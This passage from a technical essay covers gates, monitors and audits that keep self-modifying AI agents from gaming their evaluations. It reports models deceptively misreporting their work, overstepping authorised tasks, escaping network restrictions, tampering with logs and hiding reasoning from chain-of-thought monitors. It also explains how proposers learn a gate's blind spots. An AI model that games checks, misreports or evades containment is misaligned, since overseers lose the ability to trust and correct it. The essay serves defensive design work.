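In the last row, adding B makes the accepted changes worse on average. Long chains of checks also reject many improvements. Five independent checks that each pass 80% of good candidates together pass only 33% of them.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) gives a small example of errors that are not independent. A model judge assessed 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks and wrongly passed 4 of the 42 that had failed, or about 10%. If a gate required the judge to pass two attempts at the same task, and its errors were independent, about 1% of failures would get through. But all four errors were on the same task, which the agent had attempted four times, so the judge would have wrongly passed a second attempt at that task too.

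Partial overlap between the two checks' errors is probably more common than full overlap or independence. Suppose 1% of bad candidates have flaws that neither check can detect, and the checks are independent on the rest, with each still passing 5% of bad candidates overall. About 1.2% of bad candidates then pass both checks, almost five times the 0.25% expected if the checks were fully independent. About 86% of those that pass both have the undetectable flaws.

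A proposer that learns from accepted changes will therefore learn mostly from that group. B usually rejects an exploit that fools only A, so the proposer rarely learns to repeat it. After one round of retraining like that in the earlier example, the gate would pass about 86% of bad proposals instead of 1.2%.

Checks that rely on the same evidence are likely to miss the same faults. If a test program and a model reviewer both read the bug-fixing agent's own log, one false entry can lead both to the wrong result. A proof about the code and a run on real bugs share less evidence, so they are less likely to fail together.

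### Deciding which changes people should review

People can decide cases that automatic checks can't settle, but someone has to choose which cases they see. Wang and Qi let a change take effect without human approval only if it meets two conditions:

- The system has kept the old version, so undoing the change doesn't require a new edit and another verdict from the gate.
- Someone has measured how well the automatic judge agrees with a trusted reference, and the agreement is high enough.

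If either condition fails, the system records what is missing and refers the change to a person. On their platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can run automatically, but weight updates need approval.

The second condition came from a failure on the same platform. A model judge was supposed to lower its score when a few tasks dominated a set of training examples. As configured, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. It had seemed to work because it reported no error.

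To test the first condition, Wang and Qi undid prompt edits in two ways. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its old behaviour, within normal variation. When a model had to reverse the edit without seeing the old prompt, the agent's behaviour remained measurably different from before. While accepted changes were in use, they altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the old prompt can't take back answers that customers have already received.

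The experiments covered only prompt edits and were too small to establish how accurate a judge must be. Requiring a measurement is still sensible, but designers have to choose the threshold themselves.

Human review also becomes difficult at high volume. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes 300 edits a day and a careful review of each takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If a reviewer reads a random 15, a single harmful edit has a 5% chance of being among them. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of the 300 may easily miss an edit like node 114's, which looked like a change of log format.

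Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases keeps their workload manageable, but they never see the changes that the automatic checks get wrong with high confidence. Also sending them a random sample of accepted changes would give them some chance of finding these errors.

AlphaEvolve's engineers kept the amount of review manageable by sending experts only the final version of the attention code. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* similarly requires mathematics produced with AI to have either a proof that a computer can check or an expert's certification of the result. Reviewing only the top-scoring candidate saves time, but that candidate is also the most likely to have benefited from a flaw in the tests. Experts shouldn't treat its high score as a reason to check it less carefully.

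### Release decisions as an outer gate

A laboratory's decision whether to release a model is another gate, applied after all the earlier ones. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

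The new model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. The new model might have passed a gate that measured only completed tasks, but people could decide that its gains didn't make up for its other behaviour. The press accounts give no test scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next one.

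A release gate also cannot prevent harm that a model does before release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. A self-modifying agent that commits a change every ten minutes could make 15 more changes between the alert and the stop, so a system that relies on human review may need to suspend commits automatically as soon as it gets an alert.

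### Proof, measurement and hybrid gates compared

The table compares typical gates of each kind. For the hybrid gate, it assumes that a candidate must pass every check.

| | Proof gate | Measurement gate | Hybrid gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A stated property, on every input the proof covers | A better score on the test tasks, with a known error rate if the statistical test is valid | Some properties by proof and others by measurement |
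| Typical error | Rejects useful changes that nobody can prove | Accepts lucky changes, or misses small gains if it is strict | Rejects good changes that fail any one check |
| Cost | Finding a proof is often expensive, and checking it is usually cheaper | Grows with the number of tasks and repeated runs | Up to the cost of all the checks, but less if cheap ones run first |
| Changes covered | Mostly code and permissions that someone can specify precisely | Anything that runs, including prompts and weights | Anything that runs, with proofs only for the parts that someone can specify |
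| How a change can game it | Satisfies a weak specification, or exploits a false assumption about the computer | Fits the test tasks, alters the evidence or persuades the judge | Exploits a blind spot that all the checks share |

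## Making a gate hard to game and checking that it is

If all the checks in a gate share a blind spot, a proposer that learns from past verdicts will tend to find it. A gate resists gaming if its false-commit rate stays low even after the proposer has learned from its verdicts. A low rate on early proposals can't establish this, because the rate can rise as the proposals change.

A designer who claims that a gate is hard to game has to state which proposer it faced, what that proposer could see and how many attempts it had. For example, the designer might claim that the gate accepted at most 2% of worthless edits from a particular model that had already made 500 proposals and seen only the verdicts. As with any claim about false commits, the designer should also report how many real improvements the gate accepted.

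### Giving the proposer less to learn from

In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, parent agents read benchmark logs, which help them find real weaknesses but can also show them how the scorer works.

The amount of feedback depends on its form. On a test of 40 bugs, a verdict has two possible values, a total score has 41, and a list with one result per bug has about a trillion. Over 100 proposals, verdicts carry at most 100 bits of information, total scores about 536 and individual results 4,000. Transcripts can carry far more, including error messages from the scorer. By the counting argument given earlier, less feedback lowers the limit on how far a proposer can fit the test.

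A proposer that sees only a rejection makes slower progress, because it can't tell whether its edit broke something or did nothing. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing the tasks into three sets. The proposer may ask for results on the first set. The second set determines which agents and evaluators do well in the search, and the third stays unused until the search is over.

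This protects the hidden tasks better than it protects the scorer. If the same program scores all three sets, a proposer can find a flaw in it on the first set and exploit that flaw on the second. Designers also can't hide all of the gate's decisions, since a proposer that reads the incumbent's code can see which edits it accepted.

### Detectors that neither train nor select

The proposer should never see the results of some checks, and the gate should not use those results to choose between candidates. For the bug-fixing agent, one such check might compare the agent's own log with an outside record of the tests it ran.

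MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, explains the benefit with an example about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose developers have a long list of training methods, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule,

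P(aligned | passes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The developers get this 50% if they run the detector only at the end of training, discard any model that fails and start again with another method from the list. If they instead penalise failure during training, MacDermott expects the probability to stay at about 10%. In the example, a small change to the weights can make any misaligned model pass, so penalising failure would probably hide the misalignment without removing it.

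A gate also judges finished candidates, but it provides the full benefit only if developers respond to a rejection with a new design. Suppose they instead adjust the rejected model slightly and test it again, and the adjustments never change whether it is aligned. If each test gives a misaligned model an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that it passes at least one of m tests is 1 − 0.9^m.

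| Tests allowed per model | Misaligned models that eventually pass | Chance that a model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

Retrying repeatedly brings the probability back towards the original 10%, while drawing a new method from the list keeps it at 50%. If a held-out detector finds a false log in the bug-fixing agent, deleting the edit that produced it and letting the same proposer continue would be a retry. Moving the logging out of the agent's reach and restarting from an earlier version would be a redesign.

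Rejections should also be rare, because each one is evidence that the other methods on the list may not work either. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that methods developed by the same community tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that half of the methods work or that only one in 100 does. With the same detector, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 75% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after five others have failed has only a 25% chance.

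The reply also disputes that it is always better to hold a detector back. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds(aligned | passes) = odds(aligned) × P(passes | aligned) / P(passes | misaligned)

Training against a detector can make it worse at telling aligned models from misaligned ones, but can also make more of the models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, the detector would be useless, but 60% of accepted models would be aligned, compared with 50% when the detector is held out of training. Training against the detector would also save money, because only 18% of models pass the held-out detector in MacDermott's example, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. This objection to holding out the detector matters most for weight updates, which are expensive. Discarding a prompt edit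 costs little, so there is less reason to give up an independent check.

A weak detector helps little in either role. In MacDermott's own example, 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the detector, so a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several good detectors can do much better if their errors are independent. Passing two detectors as good as the one in the first example would raise the chance from 1% to 45%.

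OpenAI uses its models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, as a partly held-out detector. Monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's stated policy is to hide it from the automated graders that set rewards during training. The company's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that including a monitor in the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. However, OpenAI says it has also shown that rewarding acceptable reasoning can teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

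The policy was hard to follow. A new automated check at OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this had not damaged monitoring. Still, the incident shows that designers need to check whether a held-out detector stays out of the training loop.

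Researchers disagree about how strict that separation should be. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, citing the fairly good behaviour of current models as evidence. A designer with several detectors could test this by letting the proposer learn from one and checking whether the others still catch the remaining failures.

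### Refreshing tasks and retiring detectors

Using new tasks protects against changes that fit particular tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the worst-case error given earlier was 19 points after 100 verdicts. Replacing all 1,000 tasks after every 20 proposals would keep that error below about nine points, but testing 100 proposals would then require 5,000 tasks.

Fresh tasks with the same scorer don't remove the scorer's loopholes, so designers also need new kinds of test. Failures in actual use are a good source of these. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of entire runs before it restored limited access. This method works only after someone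 has noticed a failure, so it can't replace tests designed in advance.

Detectors also become less reliable with use. Westover and Khandelwal, in a post for Redwood Research, note that researchers limit the number of reinforcement learning steps so that the model being trained doesn't find flaws in the reward model. They argue that AI systems similarly become more likely to be misaligned as they undergo more modifications. A gate's designers could limit a model judge's use, for example by retiring it after 200 proposals. Nobody has established the right limit, so the designers would have to choose it by testing how quickly a proposer learns to fool the judge.

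### Replacing an evaluator at fixed points

An evaluator that can never change keeps its flaws, but a candidate that can change its evaluator can approve itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces evaluators only at set points, using evidence that the evaluators didn't produce. Its archive contains workspaces in which some agents do tasks, such as writing code, and others evaluate the results. Another agent edits the workspace. The process has four steps:

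1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges all the work until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators. The system scores these on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as code patches that people or tests have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor result takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
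4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps independent evidence, such as the results of executable tests.

"Best" here means having the highest cautious estimate of accuracy, such as the 5th percentile of the range consistent with the results. An evaluator that judges nine of ten cases correctly gets an estimate of about 64%. One that judges 45 of 50 correctly is also right 90% of the time, but it gets about 80% because there is more evidence of its accuracy.

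The anchor prevents a lenient evaluator from winning just because agents do well under it. An evaluator that accepts every patch would be wrong on half the cases in a balanced anchor. The system has to erase the old scores because a success rate of 80% under a lenient reviewer isn't comparable with 60% under a strict one. To limit rescoring, it spaces its checkpoints further apart each time. If each comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, the total number of scores to redo is at most twice the evaluation budget.

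Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search that kept its evaluators fixed. The table gives the best agent from each search.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing scientific papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
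| Writing Olympiad proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the most reliable because executable tests determined them. Panels of AI judges, including one that the system itself had produced, evaluated the papers and proofs. The best papers and proofs took four to five times as much search as the baseline. With about the same amount of search as the baseline, the papers' acceptance rate was 38.8%, still well above the baseline's. For proofs, an agent that used less than twice the baseline's search did no better than the baseline, and an existing prover designed by people produced a larger number of fully correct proofs than the best evolved one. Each comparison between the two methods used one search per method, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

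Iacob and colleagues also tried to make evaluators harder to fool. The baseline reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. When the Red Queen system replaced a reviewer, it turned the papers that reviewer had accepted into test cases and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and about 30% of human-written ones.

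Equal acceptance rates don't show that reviews are accurate. Half of the human papers in the data had been judged acceptable, so a reviewer that accepted only 32% of them was too strict. Nobody had established how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance. Rewarding a reviewer for rejecting all of them also penalizes it for accepting a good one.

Agents and evaluators also share much of their code, which is a weakness. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code edits changed parts that both the coder and the reviewer used. Freezing the reviewer prevents a coder from changing its current reviewer, but a fault in shared code could enter the next reviewer. The anchor would expose that fault only if it included a relevant case. The experiments measured how good the agents became but not how often they fooled their evaluators, so they give only indirect evidence of resistance to gaming.

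### Submitting changes with known answers

Designers can test any gate with candidates whose correct verdict they already know. The simplest such candidate is an unchanged copy of the incumbent. A gate with a 5% error rate should accept about five such copies in 100. If it accepts 11 or more, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, its error rate is probably higher than its designers think, or the tests aren't independent.

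Unchanged copies also show how much results vary without any edit. Wang and Qi ran the same airline agent twice, and 8% of task outcomes changed. An edit that changes 8% of outcomes may therefore have had no effect. Designers can check that the gate can still accept a useful edit by removing a valuable instruction from the incumbent and then proposing to put it back.

Running known bad changes through the gate tests whether it catches exploits. Each bad change needs a harmless counterpart, since a gate could catch every bad change by rejecting everything. In the audit of harness tampering described earlier, Wang, Zhang and Shao put each harmful edit and its counterpart at the same location and gave them the same apparent purpose, so a detector couldn't tell them apart only by recognising the style of the model that wrote them.

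The harmless counterparts showed that one detector was useless. A small model that the researchers had trained for the audit found 83.4% of the planted tampering, nearly as much as the 86.7% found by GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, compared with 9.3% for Sol. Sol had written the planted edits, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

A perfect result on planted changes gives only an upper limit on the gate's error rate. If the gate misses a fraction p of bad changes, it catches 300 independent ones with probability (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

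p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a gate catches all 300 planted changes, designers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of changes like those. Wang and Qi use the same calculation to show that limiting the miss rate to 5% takes about 59 separate failures, all of them caught. Even Sol would far exceed both limits, missing about 40 of 300 planted edits.

This limit holds only if the changes differ from one another. Wang and Qi's model judge made four errors on a single task. Counting them separately would put the upper limit on its error rate at 20%, but counting by task raises it to about 37%. Likewise, testing a gate on 300 versions of one trick gives little evidence about how it handles any other trick.

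### Deleting what a judge is supposed to measure

A model judge can return plausible scores that don't depend on the property it is supposed to judge. To check for this, Wang and Qi take a real input, remove every trace of that property and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. If the scores are the same, the judge isn't using the property. Their test took 40 model calls.

They used it on the judge mentioned earlier, which was meant to penalise imbalance between the source tasks of training examples. The table shows its average scores for one of the agents.

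| Number of source tasks | Information about imbalance | Least imbalanced set | 50% from one task | 67% from one task | About 80% from one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Included | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Removed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 6 | Included | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | Removed | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.891 | 0.832 |

The judge responded to imbalance as intended with six source tasks but did not respond to it at all with three. For a different agent, it worked with three source tasks and failed with four, five and eight. Because a judge can pass the test in one setting and fail it in another, designers should repeat the test whenever they change the model, the prompt or the form of the request.

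A more precise instruction largely fixed the problem. Wang and Qi instructed the judge to give a score of at most 0.10 if more than half of the examples came from one source task. On inputs that met this condition, the judge's score stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, while the original wording never produced a score that low.

They also checked whether the judge's settings took effect, and three did not. For example, the company's software silently removed a required output format from requests before sending them to the model. Another setting, which forced the model to use a scoring tool, didn't work with extended reasoning. Designers can find such faults by sending an input that should produce a different response if the setting works.

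A reviewer might have to penalise edits that give the bug-fixing agent access to more files. Designers could test this by submitting one such edit both with and without the part that changes access. A difference in scores would show that the reviewer detected the added access, but not that the penalty was large enough.

### An attacker with the proposer's budget

A gate can block every planted exploit and still be beaten, because the planted set is fixed and a proposer can keep searching until something works. Suppose one exploit in 200 gets past the gate. There is a 22% chance that the gate blocks all of 300 randomly chosen planted exploits and so looks safe. A proposer that tries 500 different exploits has a 92% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it in every later proposal.

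A stronger test of a gate gives an attacker the same feedback, access and number of attempts as the proposer, and a model at least as capable as the proposer's. The attacker tries to get the gate to accept changes that bring no gain on tasks the gate doesn't use. Designers should record how many attempts the attacker needs for its first success and how often it succeeds afterwards. They also need to run the attack on a copy of the system and hide the results from the real proposer.

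OpenAI tests containment in a similar way. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Containment is a different kind of safeguard from a gate, but the reason for testing it with strong models is the same, since a weak attacker's failure is little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

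The main disadvantage of attacking a gate to test it is the number of task runs required. An attack with 500 proposals and 40 tasks per proposal requires 20,000 runs for the candidates alone. After designers fix a weakness, they also need to repeat the attack, because the new gate may have another. If the attacker still fails, the result is evidence only that the gate resists attackers of similar ability who make no more attempts than this one did.

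### Warning signs in a running loop

A gate that survives an attack still needs monitoring, because the real proposer may find a weakness the attacker missed. One way to detect this is a sealed audit, a separate set of tasks and checks whose results never reach the proposer or affect individual commits. The audit should include some runs with longer time limits and some with individual safeguards removed, because an ordinary score can miss the damage these runs would reveal.

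| Warning sign | What may have happened | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Gate scores rise but the sealed audit stays flat | The proposer has fitted the tasks or exploited the scorer | Suspend commits and compare old and new versions on fresh tasks, with both the usual scorer and a different one |
| A sudden perfect score | The candidate has found the answers or changed the evidence | Hold the candidate and rerun it in a clean environment with an outside log |
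| Edits near logging, scoring or test code | The change may affect the evidence about itself | Require human review, whatever the score |
| The acceptance rate rises with no matching gain in the audit | The proposer has learned what passes | Submit unchanged copies and planted bad changes |
| A judge gives nearly constant scores | The judge may be ignoring its input | Delete the property it should measure and compare scores |

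None of these signs proves that a change is an exploit. A fix to a broken log also edits code near the log, and an agent can get a perfect score on an easy test without cheating. An audit that shows no gain may be too small to detect one. If two versions differ on a fifth of 200 audit tasks, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about three points. An audit of that size would rarely miss a real gain of ten points, but it could easily miss a gain of three.

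Testing the agent on fresh tasks with both the usual scorer and a different one helps to identify why a gain disappears. If it disappears even with the usual scorer, the agent has probably overfitted to the old tasks. If it disappears only with the other scorer, the usual one may have a loophole.

The system also needs a rule for what the agent may do while people investigate an alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Half an hour may be too long to let a self-modifying agent keep committing changes. Suspending commits immediately causes little disruption if the incumbent can keep working on ordinary tasks. If the incumbent itself may be dangerous, the whole agent has to stop.

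### Rolling back

Wang and Qi's experiments with prompt edits showed that a rollback works reliably only if the system has kept the old version. A model wrote three undos without seeing the old prompt, and they restored the original outcome on only 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks. By comparison, two runs of the unchanged agent agreed on 98% of tasks.

An average score can hide the need for a rollback. In Wang and Qi's tests of accepted changes, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the overall success rate barely moved. Designers should therefore track which tasks' results change as well as how many tasks succeed.

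A rollback also has to go back far enough to undo changes accepted by a broken gate. Suppose commit 60 made the bug-fixing agent's test program report success every time, and nobody noticed until commit 90. Removing only that edit would leave 30 later changes that the gate had accepted on false evidence. The system should instead return to version 59, repair the gate and resubmit the later changes. If it labels every score with the evaluator that produced it, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, it can also find and erase the false scores.

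The proposer may need a rollback too. If it keeps a memory of accepted changes or was trained on them, it can still reproduce the exploit after the agent's old code is restored. Designers can restore the version of the proposer from before commit 60 and add the exploit and a harmless counterpart to their planted changes. Commits should resume only after the repaired gate rejects the exploit and accepts or rejects the counterpart on its merits.
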